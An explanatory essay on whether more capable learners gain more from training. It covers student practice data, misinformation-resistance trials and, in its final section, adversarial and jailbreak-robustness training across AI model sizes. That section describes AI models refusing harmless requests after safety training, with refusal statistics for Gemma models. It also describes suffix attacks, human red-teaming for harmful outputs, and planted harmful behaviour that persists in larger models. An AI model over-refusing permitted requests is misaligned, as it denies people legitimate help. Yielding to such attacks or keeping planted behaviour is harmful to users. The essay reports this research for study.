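Students had practised each skill anywhere from a few times to several hundred. In one online college course, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the answers. Because learning usually slows down, a straight line through a student's first five attempts may be steep. A line through 300 attempts will be almost flat, since most of them came after the student had stopped improving. Two students who learn in the same way could therefore get different slopes if one practised longer, and two who learn at very different speeds early on could both get slopes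 near zero if they practised long enough afterwards.

Lee and colleagues' first refit kept every student and skill but used only the first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated variation in learning rate rose in 18, and the median change was an increase of 118%. The average learning rate also rose, typically by 18%, so the variation grew less relative to the average than in absolute terms. Variation in starting knowledge hardly changed. Every student who practises a skill answers a first question on it, so removing later answers has little effect on the estimated start.

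In the second refit, they modelled sequences of up to ten attempts separately from longer ones. Only nine datasets had enough of both. In all nine, learning rates varied more in the short sequences, and the typical estimate was more than three times that for the long ones. In a high-school geometry dataset, for example, the short and long sequences gave these results:

| Sequences | Average gain per attempt (log-odds) | Standard deviation between students | Rate one SD above average, compared with one SD below |
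|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten attempts | 0.204 | 0.103 | 3 times as fast |
| More than ten attempts | 0.080 | 0.014 | 1.4 times as fast |

Tutoring software can make fast learners hard to detect, because much of it moves students on as soon as they succeed. Suppose a program does this after three correct answers in a row. A fast learner who gets the first question wrong and the next three right leaves after four attempts, while a slow learner takes thirty. Four answers are too few to distinguish rapid learning from luck, so the model estimates a rate close to the average for the fast learner. The slow learner's estimate rests on much better evidence, and those thirty answers also count for more in the overall fit. If the fast learner had stayed for ten questions and got nearly all of them right, the steep rise in accuracy would have been easier to detect.

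Capping sequences at ten attempts doesn't replace the missing answers from fast learners, and some short sequences come from students who stopped because they were bored or discouraged. Lee and colleagues therefore don't treat either refit as an estimate of the true variation in learning rate. They say it may be larger than Koedinger and colleagues thought, smaller, or about the same.

Repeating the original analysis with more students doesn't address this criticism if the new students also practised for different lengths of time. Beauchesne and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their app chooses exercises almost regardless of how well a student is doing. But students could still stop when they liked, and they gave only about 51 answers each on average. With so little data per student, the model pulls individual estimates towards the average, which makes students look more alike.

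The exception for languages is also less certain. Four of the six language datasets had no sequence longer than 26 attempts. In the Chinese vocabulary dataset, where learning rates varied most, nobody practised a word more than four times. Some of the extra variation could come from the short sequences rather than the demands of memorising.

A better test would give every student the same number of questions on each skill, including students who had already mastered it. Simpson and colleagues planned to examine parts of MATHia that work this way, where they expected to find larger differences in learning rate.

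### Learning before the first question

Skycak's main objection is that students usually had a lecture or some reading before they began to practise, and the model counts whatever they learned from it as starting knowledge.

Suppose two pupils would each get 30% of the questions right before a lesson, and the lesson raises one to 75% and the other to 55%. They then practise, and each gains 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. In the model, the pupils would have different starting points and the same learning rate. Yet the first gained nearly twice as much from the lesson (1.95 in log-odds, against 1.05), and so needs about ten fewer attempts to master the skill.

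Skycak thinks people differ greatly in how much they can generalise from an explanation, and gives an example from teaching calculus. One gifted seventh-grader solved about 400 problems in a year and scored 5, the top mark, on a college-level exam. A class of five accelerated students solved about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. However, Skycak taught these few students in different ways, and the seventh-grader had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak. The example shows that the number of practice problems can be a poor guide to what students learn, but it doesn't show how common such large differences are.

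Koedinger and colleagues attribute differences in starting level to earlier experience, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They propose counting these experiences before a course begins and checking whether they explain who starts ahead. A test before the lesson would also help by separating what students already knew from what they learned by listening. Without such a test, the practice records can at most show that students gain similarly from practice, not from a whole course.

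Koedinger and colleagues therefore go well beyond their data when they conclude that anyone can learn anything given favourable conditions and enough practice. They acknowledge that many people don't have such conditions or won't put in the practice. But even someone who had the conditions and was willing to practise might learn very little from lectures in advanced mathematics, and need far more practice than their classmates.

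### Prior knowledge in 493 studies

Simonsmeier and colleagues analysed 493 studies that used ordinary tests before and after learning, with 8,776 results from 126,050 participants. On average, prior knowledge correlated with later knowledge (0.534) but hardly at all with normalised gain (−0.059).

The first correlation seems to be partly causal. In nine randomised experiments, researchers gave some participants extra relevant knowledge before the main lesson, and those participants tended to know more afterwards. Intelligence explained little of the correlation. Controlling for it, which was possible in 45 studies, lowered the correlation only from 0.515 to 0.479.

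The two averages give less support than they first seem to for the idea that people who start ahead stay ahead without learning any faster, because the results behind the second average varied widely. In some studies the learners who knew more gained much more than the others, and in some they gained much less. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from −0.688 to 0.621.

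If learners had gained equally in every study, the correlations would have differed from zero only by chance. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for only about 3% of the variation, so an average near zero doesn't mean that gains were equal. Regression to the mean lowers such correlations, so the true average may be somewhat higher.

The average doesn't show that knowledge has no effect on learning either, because knowledge can help and hinder at the same time. Simonsmeier and colleagues list five ways in which it helps:

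- It directs attention to what matters, so a chess player watching a game looks at the threatened pieces first.
- It makes new information easier to interpret and remember.
- It lets people group details into larger units, which saves space in working memory.
- It tells them which ways of solving a problem are likely to work, and gives them material for inventing better ones.
- It helps them judge whether a source is credible and a claim plausible.

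They also list five ways in which it hinders:

- Wrong or incomplete knowledge leads to wrong conclusions. A child who knows that the ground looks flat may decide that the Earth is a disc.
- People who have solved many similar problems look only at the features that mattered before, and can miss a better solution.
- Long practice makes a procedure automatic and therefore hard to change.
- Facts about the same subject interfere with one another, as when someone who has had several phone numbers recalls an old one.
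- Correct knowledge of one subject can mislead in another. A pupil who knows that 8 is more than 4 may think that 1/8 is more than 1/4.

A pupil who is good with whole numbers may therefore follow the arithmetic in a lesson on fractions easily and still misunderstand what a fraction is. If her knowledge helps her about as much as it hinders her, it will seem to make no difference to how much she gains from the lesson. If the teacher warns the class about the misunderstanding, her knowledge should hinder her less and become an advantage.

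Prior knowledge was more of an advantage when the instruction demanded more thought from learners, which matches the older finding that discovery methods favour able students. It also helped more when the teaching included written material. The average correlation between prior knowledge and gains was 0.219 in studies with written material and −0.194, not clearly different from zero, in studies without it. Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicts the result for written material. They found it by testing many possible influences, so it needs confirming.

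They also suggest that learners may need a certain amount of prior knowledge but benefit little from having more. A pupil who can't yet handle whole numbers will struggle with fractions, but one who calculates with whole numbers slightly faster than her classmates may have no advantage. Schools usually teach fractions only to pupils who can already handle whole numbers, so a study of an ordinary class would find that prior knowledge hardly affects learning. The same could be true of the practice records. Most of those students had met the prerequisites for their course or were the usual age for it, and their rates of learning might have differed much more if some had lacked the basics.

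## Who gains from training people to resist deception

In most of the studies so far, people were learning chess, algebra or lists of words, and nobody was trying to make them fail. Defensive training prepares people for someone who is trying to deceive them, such as a scammer or the author of a false news story. It is the nearest human equivalent of training an AI model to withstand attacks.

Much of the research concerns false news. Some trials test media-literacy training, which teaches people how to check a story, for example by finding where a photograph first appeared. Others test inoculation, which warns people about a manipulative technique and shows them a weakened example, such as an absurd scare story, to help them recognise real attempts at manipulation.

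### Harder to fool before training

People who are harder to fool before training don't necessarily gain more from it. In the standard equation, b1 is their head start and b3 is any difference in how much they gain. Much of the research on who falls for misinformation is about the head start, b1.

*The Psychology of Misinformation Across the Lifespan* (Edelson, Reyna and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on who believes misinformation. People who know more about health, science or politics tend to believe less misinformation about that subject, and so do people with more education or better numeracy. Numeracy can help with claims such as one that a US database lists 2,605 infant deaths after vaccination, which sounds alarming until you ask how many infants were vaccinated.

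Knowledge protects people only if they use it. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Familiarity with technology may not protect people either. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) found that better-educated people in an Indian city spotted more false political stories, but people who said they understood WhatsApp well spotted fewer.

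Most people are fairly good at telling true news from false without any training. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled the judgements of 194,438 people in 40 countries, who rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. It concludes that most people have the necessary skills but may sometimes lack the motivation to use them. If so, a course that mainly reminds people to pay attention might help everyone about equally, whereas a course that teaches a difficult skill might favour fast learners.

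### How suspicion can pass for skill

Anyone can catch every false story by calling every story false. Researchers therefore need to measure discernment, the ability to tell true material from false, separately from general suspicion. Suppose a test contains ten false stories and ten true ones:

| | False stories called false | True stories called false | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
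| Before training | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| After training, if people are only more suspicious | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| After training, if people are more discerning | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A researcher who looked only at the false stories would see the same improvement in both cases, from six to eight.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime studies of radar operators, separates the two. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains that it describes each person by how well they can tell the categories apart and by how readily they choose one of them. A common measure of the first is

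d′ = z(share of false stories called false) − z(share of true stories called false)

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In the table, d′ is 1.09 before training. It stays at 1.09 if people only become more suspicious, and rises to 1.68 if they become more discerning.

Research on lie detection shows the same trade-off. People usually assume that others are telling the truth, so they judge true messages more accurately than lies. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* describes experiments in which people who were made suspicious of the sender became better at catching lies but worse at recognising the truth.

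Suspicion can also make gains seem to depend on ability. Suppose a warning makes everyone more suspicious by the same amount (half a unit of z) but no better at telling true stories from false ones. A person who used to catch 50% of false stories will now catch 69%, and a person who used to catch 90% will catch 96%. On a test with only false stories, the weaker person seems to have gained 19 points and the stronger one only 6. If more able people take the warning more seriously, they could seem to gain more instead. A trial that tests people only on false material is therefore weak evidence about who became more discerning.

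Researchers still disagree about whether inoculation improves discernment, as Stafford recounts. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed eight earlier studies and found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no more discerning. An independent experiment the next year found the same. In 2025, proponents of inoculation replied with an analysis of 33 of their own experiments, covering more than 37,000 people, in which discernment improved and general suspicion did not rise.

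Stafford thinks this reply makes inoculation more credible but doesn't settle the matter. Having 33 experiments would not correct any flaw they shared, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to recognise. The critics have since published another negative result. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the inoculation game *Bad News* made people better at telling true Indian headlines from fake ones.

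Some striking results don't help settle this question. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed young British Instagram users a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a later poll, 60% of those who had seen the video recognised the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. But the poll used only one headline, which was manipulative, so it didn't test whether the video also made people suspicious of honest headlines.

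Trials that also test belief in true stories have had mixed results. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* reports this effect among American adults. In a Hungarian experiment, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, training reduced belief in false political news by 0.27 standard deviations four weeks later and left belief in true political news unchanged.

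### The same tips in three populations

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested a list of tips that Facebook had promoted in 14 countries. The list had ten tips in the American version and six in the Indian one. One tip tells readers to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are.

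People then rated headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The researchers measured discernment as the average rating of mainstream headlines minus the average rating of false ones. They ran the experiment on a sample chosen to represent the American public, on Hindi speakers recruited online, and on voters in a largely rural part of northern India:

| | United States | India, online | India, rural |
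|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| College graduates | 32% | 76% | 6% |
| Change in rating of false headlines | −0.196 | −0.126 | About 0 |
| Change in rating of mainstream headlines | −0.046 | −0.071 | About 0 |
| Gain in discernment, in rating points | 0.146 | 0.063 | About 0 |
| Gain as a share of untrained discernment | 26.5% | 17.5% | No detectable gain |

Education may not be the reason the online group in India gained more from the tips than the less educated rural group, because the two groups also differed in many other ways. About 90% of the online group used WhatsApp, compared with 11% of the rural group. The online group was also younger and more interested in politics. Its members read the headlines on a screen, while interviewers read them aloud to the rural group because literacy in the area was low. Many rural participants may have had little practice judging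 online headlines.

An exploratory analysis suggests that familiarity mattered. Among WhatsApp users, the tips had similar effects in both Indian samples. But only about 400 people in the rural sample used WhatsApp, so the estimate for them is imprecise.

The difference in discernment gains between the Indian samples could also be due to chance. The online group gained 0.057 points more, with a standard error of 0.039, which is not statistically significant. The clearest difference is that the tips lowered ratings of both false and mainstream headlines significantly more in the online group, which was more educated.

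In the United States, the tips mainly reduced belief in headlines that untrained people already found implausible, as good advice should. Guess and colleagues found no such pattern in the Indian online sample, and suggest that people there became more sceptical of headlines in general.

Education doesn't explain the American result either. The share of graduates in the American sample was less than half that in the Indian online sample, yet the American gain in points was more than twice as large. The gains look closer as percentages because untrained Americans were more discerning, scoring about 0.55 points compared with 0.36 in the Indian online sample.

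This may be partly because more of the Americans took in the advice. Among people who received the tips, 66% of the Americans could answer questions about them afterwards, compared with 28% of the online Indian sample. If the tips helped only those who could answer, their average gain was almost the same in both countries, at 0.223 points in the United States and 0.221 in India. That is a strong assumption, since someone who failed the questions might still have learned something useful.

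Americans who took in the tips were more likely to be graduates and to know about politics, although most of the differences were modest. Ability might therefore have more effect on whether people absorb brief advice than on how much they then benefit from it. If so, a clearer or longer lesson could shrink the advantage of higher-ability people.

The gains also faded within about three weeks. The American gain fell from 0.146 to 0.050, and the researchers could no longer detect a gain in India.

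### An hour's lesson and a four-month course

Two trials in Bihar, India's poorest state, tested training more extensive than a list of tips. During the 2019 general election, Badrinathan sent interviewers to the homes of 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya, where they spent up to an hour with each person. Two-thirds of the participants learned how to trace the origin of a photograph and use a fact-checking website, and went through corrections of four false political stories. The others heard about plastic pollution.

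About two weeks later, the interviewers showed everyone 12 false stories and two true ones. The training made no detectable difference on average. People correctly identified a mean of 9.91 of the 12 false stories, so the test left little room for improvement.

The trial could also have missed a small effect. Its margin of error allows for a gain of up to about 0.12 standard deviations. In the Indian online sample, the tips had lowered belief in false headlines by 0.11. The hour of teaching could therefore have worked about as well as the tips.

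Political loyalty made a clearer difference than ability. Among people who did not support the ruling party, the training raised the number of false pro-government stories they identified by 0.28. Among the party's supporters, it lowered that number by 0.14. Badrinathan thinks the supporters resisted corrections that reflected badly on their side. With each step of education, the training lowered people's confidence in their answers by a further 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can become less sure without making fewer mistakes.

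*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) then tested a full course with 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. The study randomly assigned about half of the villages to the course and the rest to lessons in conversational English. The course had four 90-minute lessons over 14 weeks, with homework in between. It covered biases in thinking, ways to check sources, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims. Pupils attended about three of the four lessons on average.

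In the following weeks, the pupils rated four true and four false statements about health. The course improved discernment by 0.32 standard deviations, or by 35% according to an article by Amar in The Wire. It also improved pupils' decisions about which stories to share by 0.21 standard deviations. In a follow-up of 2,059 pupils four months later, the gain in discernment was still 0.26.

The training did more than make the pupils suspicious. At first they doubted true statements slightly more, but this effect was no longer detectable after four months. By then they were better at rejecting false political stories, which the course had not covered, and they rated true ones almost exactly as untrained pupils did.

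It is tempting to conclude that length was what the earlier training had lacked. Amar and colleagues lean towards this view, and found that pupils who attended only one lesson showed no gain. But they warn that pupils who kept coming may have differed from those who stopped. The two Bihar trials also differed in many other ways:

| | Badrinathan's visits | Classroom course |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Adults, mostly men, with their own smartphones | Village pupils, few with their own phones |
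| Teaching | Up to an hour, one to one | Six hours, in classes |
| Subject | Politics, during an election | Health |
| Test | 12 false stories, 2 true | 4 false statements, 4 true |
| Organiser | Visiting interviewers | A trusted state agency |
| Gain | None detected | 0.32 standard deviations |

Any of these could explain part of the result. Amar and colleagues did not have the budget to test courses of different lengths, and they can't tell which parts of their course produced the effect. Schoenberger reports that the next study, in Brazilian public schools, will compare two ways of teaching media literacy.

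The course's success makes it harder to blame low ability for the earlier failures. Many children in Bihar read below grade level, and the pupils still learned to tell true claims from false ones. But these pupils may not have been typical of the area. They had volunteered for extra lessons and had stayed in school until at least eighth grade, in a state where 42% of pupils drop out before tenth. The rural adults who gained nothing from the tips may have had much less schooling.

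The classroom trial also offers the best direct test of whether prior knowledge affects the gain. Amar and colleagues checked whether the effects depended on pupils' basic science knowledge and found no consistent pattern. The trial was large enough that a big advantage for knowledgeable pupils would probably have shown up. By the formula given earlier, the 12,008 pupils who completed the first follow-up survey would give 80% power to detect an interaction of about 0.1 standard deviations, or somewhat larger because pupils in the same village resemble one another.

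The study still did not test whether general ability changes the effect of training. The researchers measured reading skill before the course, but they used it to adjust the average effect and did not list it among the traits that might change the effect. Science knowledge may also be a poor proxy for reasoning ability in a course about judging sources.

The course did widen the gap between boys and girls in willingness to act against misinformation, such as by correcting a friend. Boys were already more willing, and the course raised willingness only among them. Amar and colleagues attribute this to social norms that discourage girls from confronting people. Boys and girls gained about equally in discernment, so a wider gap in willingness to act doesn't have to mean that one group learned more.

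### Who benefits most from inoculation

*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants. It found that inoculation reduced the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. The analysis tested whether results varied with age, gender, country, type of treatment, method of data collection and study design. It did not test ability or education, so it leaves open whether either affects how much people gain from inoculation.

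Both of its outcomes also concern only misleading content, so even if it had compared people by education, it could not have shown whether educated people had become more discerning or just more suspicious.

The most direct test concerns overconfidence. Binnendyk, Wang and colleagues, in *Does overconfidence undermine misinformation interventions?*, gave 492 people an inoculation and compared them with 508 who had none. Everyone rated ten items, some manipulative and some neutral, so the researchers could measure discernment. Each result below is a coefficient from their model:

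| | Effect on discernment |
|---|---|
| Inoculation, for someone with an overconfidence score of zero | +0.75 |
| Each extra unit of overconfidence, without inoculation | −0.53 |
| Change in the benefit of inoculation for each extra unit of overconfidence | −0.23 |

Overconfident people started out worse at the task and gained less from inoculation, which resembles magnification. They may have paid less attention to advice they thought they didn't need.

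The evidence for the difference in gain is weak, though. Its p-value is 0.042, just under the usual threshold, and the participants came from a convenience sample. In a second experiment, with 1,005 people, fact-checks also worked slightly less well on overconfident people. A fact-check lowered belief by about 1.01 points, and each unit of overconfidence reduced that effect by 0.06 points. Overconfidence also differs from low ability, because very capable people can be overconfident.

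There is even less evidence on whether other traits affect how much people gain from training. Edelson and colleagues cite two studies in which people with better numeracy were better at judging misinformation, but this finding concerns their skill before training. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an answer that first comes to mind, should make people harder to fool for similar reasons, but that doesn't mean it also helps them learn from training. Guess and colleagues analysed intuitive thinking style in an appendix to their study of the Facebook tips, but drew no conclusion about it in the main article.

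Results about news may not apply to phishing, lies told face to face or biases in reasoning. An employee who understands how web addresses work might gain more from a phishing course than a colleague who doesn't, or might already know everything in it. A company can also easily misjudge a phishing course if it only sends staff fake scam messages and counts how many people click. Staff who have stopped opening genuine invoices would appear well trained, because the test includes no genuine messages.

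### Which of the four views fits

The classroom trial fits the view that people start at different levels but gain about equally, at least for science knowledge. It deserves the most weight because it is the largest of these trials and included true statements as well as false ones. The overconfidence result and the evidence that educated Americans were more likely to take in the tips both point towards magnification, but both effects are modest and neither study isolated general ability.

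Compensation has little support here. None of these trials has shown that training improved discernment more in people who were easier to fool. As in memory training, compensation is more plausible when a course teaches a specific technique that some people already use, such as tracing a photograph to its source.

Differences in teaching method may best explain these results. Readers given a short list of tips must work out for themselves how to apply them, and earlier research found that this kind of teaching favours able learners. A course with examples, practice and a teacher gives learners more help with this. That would explain why tips failed among rural adults while a course succeeded among village pupils, and why science knowledge made no consistent difference to what the pupils learned.

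But that explanation relies on comparing different people in different trials. To test it, researchers would have to measure reasoning ability first, then randomly assign people of higher and lower ability to the tips, the course or an unrelated lesson. They would also need to test everyone on equal numbers of true and false stories, all hard enough that even the best performers could still improve.

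## Whether larger AI models gain more from robustness training

AI researchers can run an experiment that psychologists can't. They can take a family of models that differ mainly in size, give each the same defensive training, and attack it before and after that training. A model's size is its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models usually do better on many kinds of tasks, so size is a rough stand-in for general ability.

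Some researchers expect larger models to gain more. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) suggests that larger models "may be better able to learn safety classification" from a limited set of examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) concludes that adversarial training "becomes more and more effective on larger models". This may be because larger models can learn what many attacks have in common, while smaller ones learn only to resist the particular attacks they have seen. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares the safety of many models, suggests that models below a certain size may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles.

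The suggestion in *Beyond Safe Data* comes from models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. After ordinary safety training, the larger models were much better at classifying text as safe or unsafe. But this compares scores after training, and the larger models might have scored higher even without it.

### The same training at many sizes

Howe and colleagues ran the most direct test, using two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion). They first trained each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, such as telling spam from ordinary email or positive film reviews from negative ones. They then attacked the models by adding a short string of nonsense to the text to try to change the model's answer.

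Attack success rates exclude texts that a model misclassifies even without an attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes did not count against its robustness. Small models also made few such mistakes on the easier tasks. The smallest Pythia model classified about 98% of the emails correctly, and the largest about 99%.

The researchers then did adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples with the correct answers. Up to 800 of those came from the pool, and the rest came from ordinary texts.

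On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, so the models had not become robust by, for example, labeling every email as spam.

Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given level of robustness, which researchers call greater sample efficiency. But larger models also needed more computation, because the computation required to process a text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it would have to learn from about 1/1,500 as much text to use the same amount of computation in training.

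### A head start or a faster rate

Needing fewer examples sounds like learning faster, but it could also come from starting closer to the goal. Suppose each round lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by 1 for both a small and a large model, and the large model starts out more robust:

| Rounds of training | Attack success, small model | Attack success, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 80% |
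| 2 | 72% | 35% |
| 4 | 26% | 7% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 1% |

Both models learn at the same rate, but the large one gets down to 5% after 4.3 rounds and the small one after 5.9. The large model's advantage would be bigger if later rounds had less effect than earlier ones. If each drop of 1 in the log-odds required doubling the training, the large model would need only about a third as many examples as the small one.

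Howe and colleagues describe a pattern much like the one in the table. They write that large and small models "benefit proportionally", meaning that a larger model keeps any advantage it starts with but doesn't increase it. When they plotted attack success in log-odds, the models in each family improved at comparable rates, so b3 in the standard equation was close to zero. Gains that are equal in log-odds can still be unequal in percentage points. Students' practice records show a similar pattern, with starting points varying much more than rates of learning.

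The same researchers conclude that adversarial training grows more effective with model size, but this doesn't require a steeper improvement on the attack used in training. Their conclusion draws on other measures. Larger models reached a given level with fewer examples, and their training carried over better to one kind of unfamiliar attack. The researchers also considered how much computation an attacker would need, which isn't a measure of what the model gained.

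Larger models also don't start out more robust on every task. Before adversarial training, the attack on film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. If training preserves a model's initial advantage, developers can't assume that larger models will end up more robust on every task.

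### A complication in the training schedule

The models' training differed slightly. As a model improves, weak attacks stop working on it, so Howe and colleagues searched longer for attacks in later rounds. The search rose steadily from 8 steps in the first round to 64 in the last, but the smallest Pythia model had 60 rounds and the largest had only five.

According to the published formula, the fifth-round search ran for 64 steps against the largest model and about 13 against the smallest. The largest model had therefore trained against much stronger attacks after the same 5,000 examples. Models probably learn more from stronger attacks, so the difference in attacks, rather than in learning ability, could explain some of the larger models' apparent sample efficiency.

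Another comparison partly avoids this problem. Each model received adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as its original training, including the computation spent searching for attacks. Because every Pythia model was originally trained on the same amount of text, models of every size processed roughly the same amount of text in this adversarial training. The larger models were still harder to attack afterwards, but many of them had been harder to attack beforehand, so this doesn't show that they gained more.

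The finding of comparable rates is also limited because it comes from comparing curves on graphs, without an estimate of how much the slopes differ or how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The results are consistent with either a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage for larger models, the latter especially if stronger training attacks helped them keep pace.

### Attacks the models had not practised against

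Developers rarely know in advance which attacks their models will face, so it matters whether the training carries over to others. Howe and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on how the new attack differed from the old one:

| Training attack | Test attack | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, at the end of the text | Longer search of the same kind | Similar improvement at every size |
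| Strong, at the end of the text | A weaker attack of another kind | No advantage either way |
| Random strings | Strong | Small models improved more |
| Strong, at the end of the text | Strong, 90% of the way through | Larger models often improved more |
| Strong, at the end of the text | Strong, at the beginning | No size improved reliably |

Training on random strings lowered the strong attack's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models improved less. The researchers suspect that small models use simple rules to recognise attacks, and that merely seeing texts with unexpected endings improves those rules. Larger models may already do this and need harder examples to improve.

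This looks like compensation, but the small models may also have had far more training. With random strings, the schedule gave the smallest model 250 rounds and the largest five. If the researchers had stopped training every model after the same number of rounds, the difference might have been smaller.

The fourth row of the table is the best evidence that larger models gain more. The researchers trained Pythia models on attacks with the nonsense string at the end of an email, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their new robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. The larger models seem to have learned something less tied to the string's position.

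The model size needed to handle the moved string depended on the task. Every Qwen2.5 model handled it in emails, but the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, failed on the harder task of choosing the less harmful of two AI conversations. When the string was at the very beginning, training gave even the largest Pythia models little reliable protection, though the researchers ran that test only once because it was expensive.

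These are also small models by current standards, and most of the experiments concerned classification. The researchers also attacked Qwen2.5 models that write answers, and found that larger ones more reliably kept refusing harmful requests. They attribute this to the developer's earlier safety training. But they didn't test the same models without that training, so the result doesn't show how much each size gained from it.

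### Earlier evidence

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They hired 324 people to try to get harmful responses from the models and collected 38,961 attempts. Some of the models had no safety training. Others had learned from human feedback: people chose the better of two responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the first model trained to produce responses that the second scored highly.

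Because the experiment included trained and untrained models of each size, it provides the data points needed to measure gain. The answer depended on who did the scoring:

- The people who made the attempts rated their own success from 0 to 4. These ratings showed no clear trend with size, with or without the training.
- The model that predicted human choices also scored the conversations. On this measure, size made no difference to untrained models, but larger trained models were less harmful. The training therefore seemed to help larger models more.

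The second result is weaker than it looks, because the score came from the same kind of model that had guided the training. A larger model might have learned to score well without becoming much harder to manipulate. The training also differed by size, since each model learned from a scoring model as large as itself. A 52-billion-parameter model may have gained more because its scoring model was better.

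The human ratings were also unreliable. When Ganguli and colleagues had other people review 1,000 of the conversations, the reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. With noisy ratings and only three model sizes, the experiment could have missed a real trend.

Other safety experiments point in the opposite direction, with training removing deliberately planted harmful behaviour less well from larger models than from smaller ones.

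Research on image classifiers goes back further. An attacker can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by slightly changing the photograph's pixels. Howe and colleagues cite studies in which deeper or wider networks were more robust to such attacks. Two later projects measured how robustness grows with computation, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The second used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Both concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem.

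These projects measured robustness after training. For image classifiers, this may reflect the gain from training more closely than it would for language models, because classifiers of any size usually fail almost completely against strong attacks without adversarial training. If every network starts with near-zero robustness, nearly all of its final robustness is gain, and larger networks would have gained more from adversarial training, though not enough to make them safe.

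*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that, across many image models, attack success rates were about 13 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. But it compared finished models that had been trained in different ways, so it doesn't show how much each gained from a shared defence. Many of the tests also used random changes or ordinary image damage instead of changes chosen to defeat a particular model.

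### Before and after defensive training

Some newer studies test large language models before and after the same kind of defensive training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 to resist jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the jailbreak version of a request with its own refusal of the plain version.

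The results below are for a test set of harmful requests called ClearHarm. The last three columns give the gain on the three scales used earlier:

| Model | Attack success before | After | Points | Share removed | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 54.4% | 2.1% | 52.3 | 96% | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 71.3% | 3.5% | 67.8 | 95% | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 88.8% | 33.7% | 55.1 | 62% | 2.7 |
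| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 76.4% | 11.0% | 65.4 | 86% | 3.3 |

The larger Gemma 3 model gained more from robustness training on all three scales. The larger Gemma 2 model gained more points than the smaller one, but training removed about the same share of successful attacks in both.

Irpan and colleagues also tried a version of consistency training that works on a model's internal activity, and a method that trains a model to prefer its good response over its bad one. Three methods, two model families and two sets of jailbreaks give 12 comparisons between a larger and a smaller model. The larger model gained more in log-odds in 11 of them. This supports the expectation better than the main experiment by Howe and colleagues does, although the 12 results come from the same four models and are far from independent.

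Some of the larger models' gain came with more refusals of harmless requests. After preference training, the larger Gemma 3 model answered 76% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, down from 97%, while the smaller model's rate fell from 98% to 91%. Consistency training lowered both models' rates by roughly six to eight points, so indiscriminate refusal is a less likely explanation for the larger model's greater gain from that method. But this test had only 105 harmless requests, and a second test had 86.

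The models' training also differed. Each model trained on its own responses, which were probably better in the larger models. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each model and kept only examples where that model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of size, though they are still relevant to developers, who would adapt the training in similar ways.

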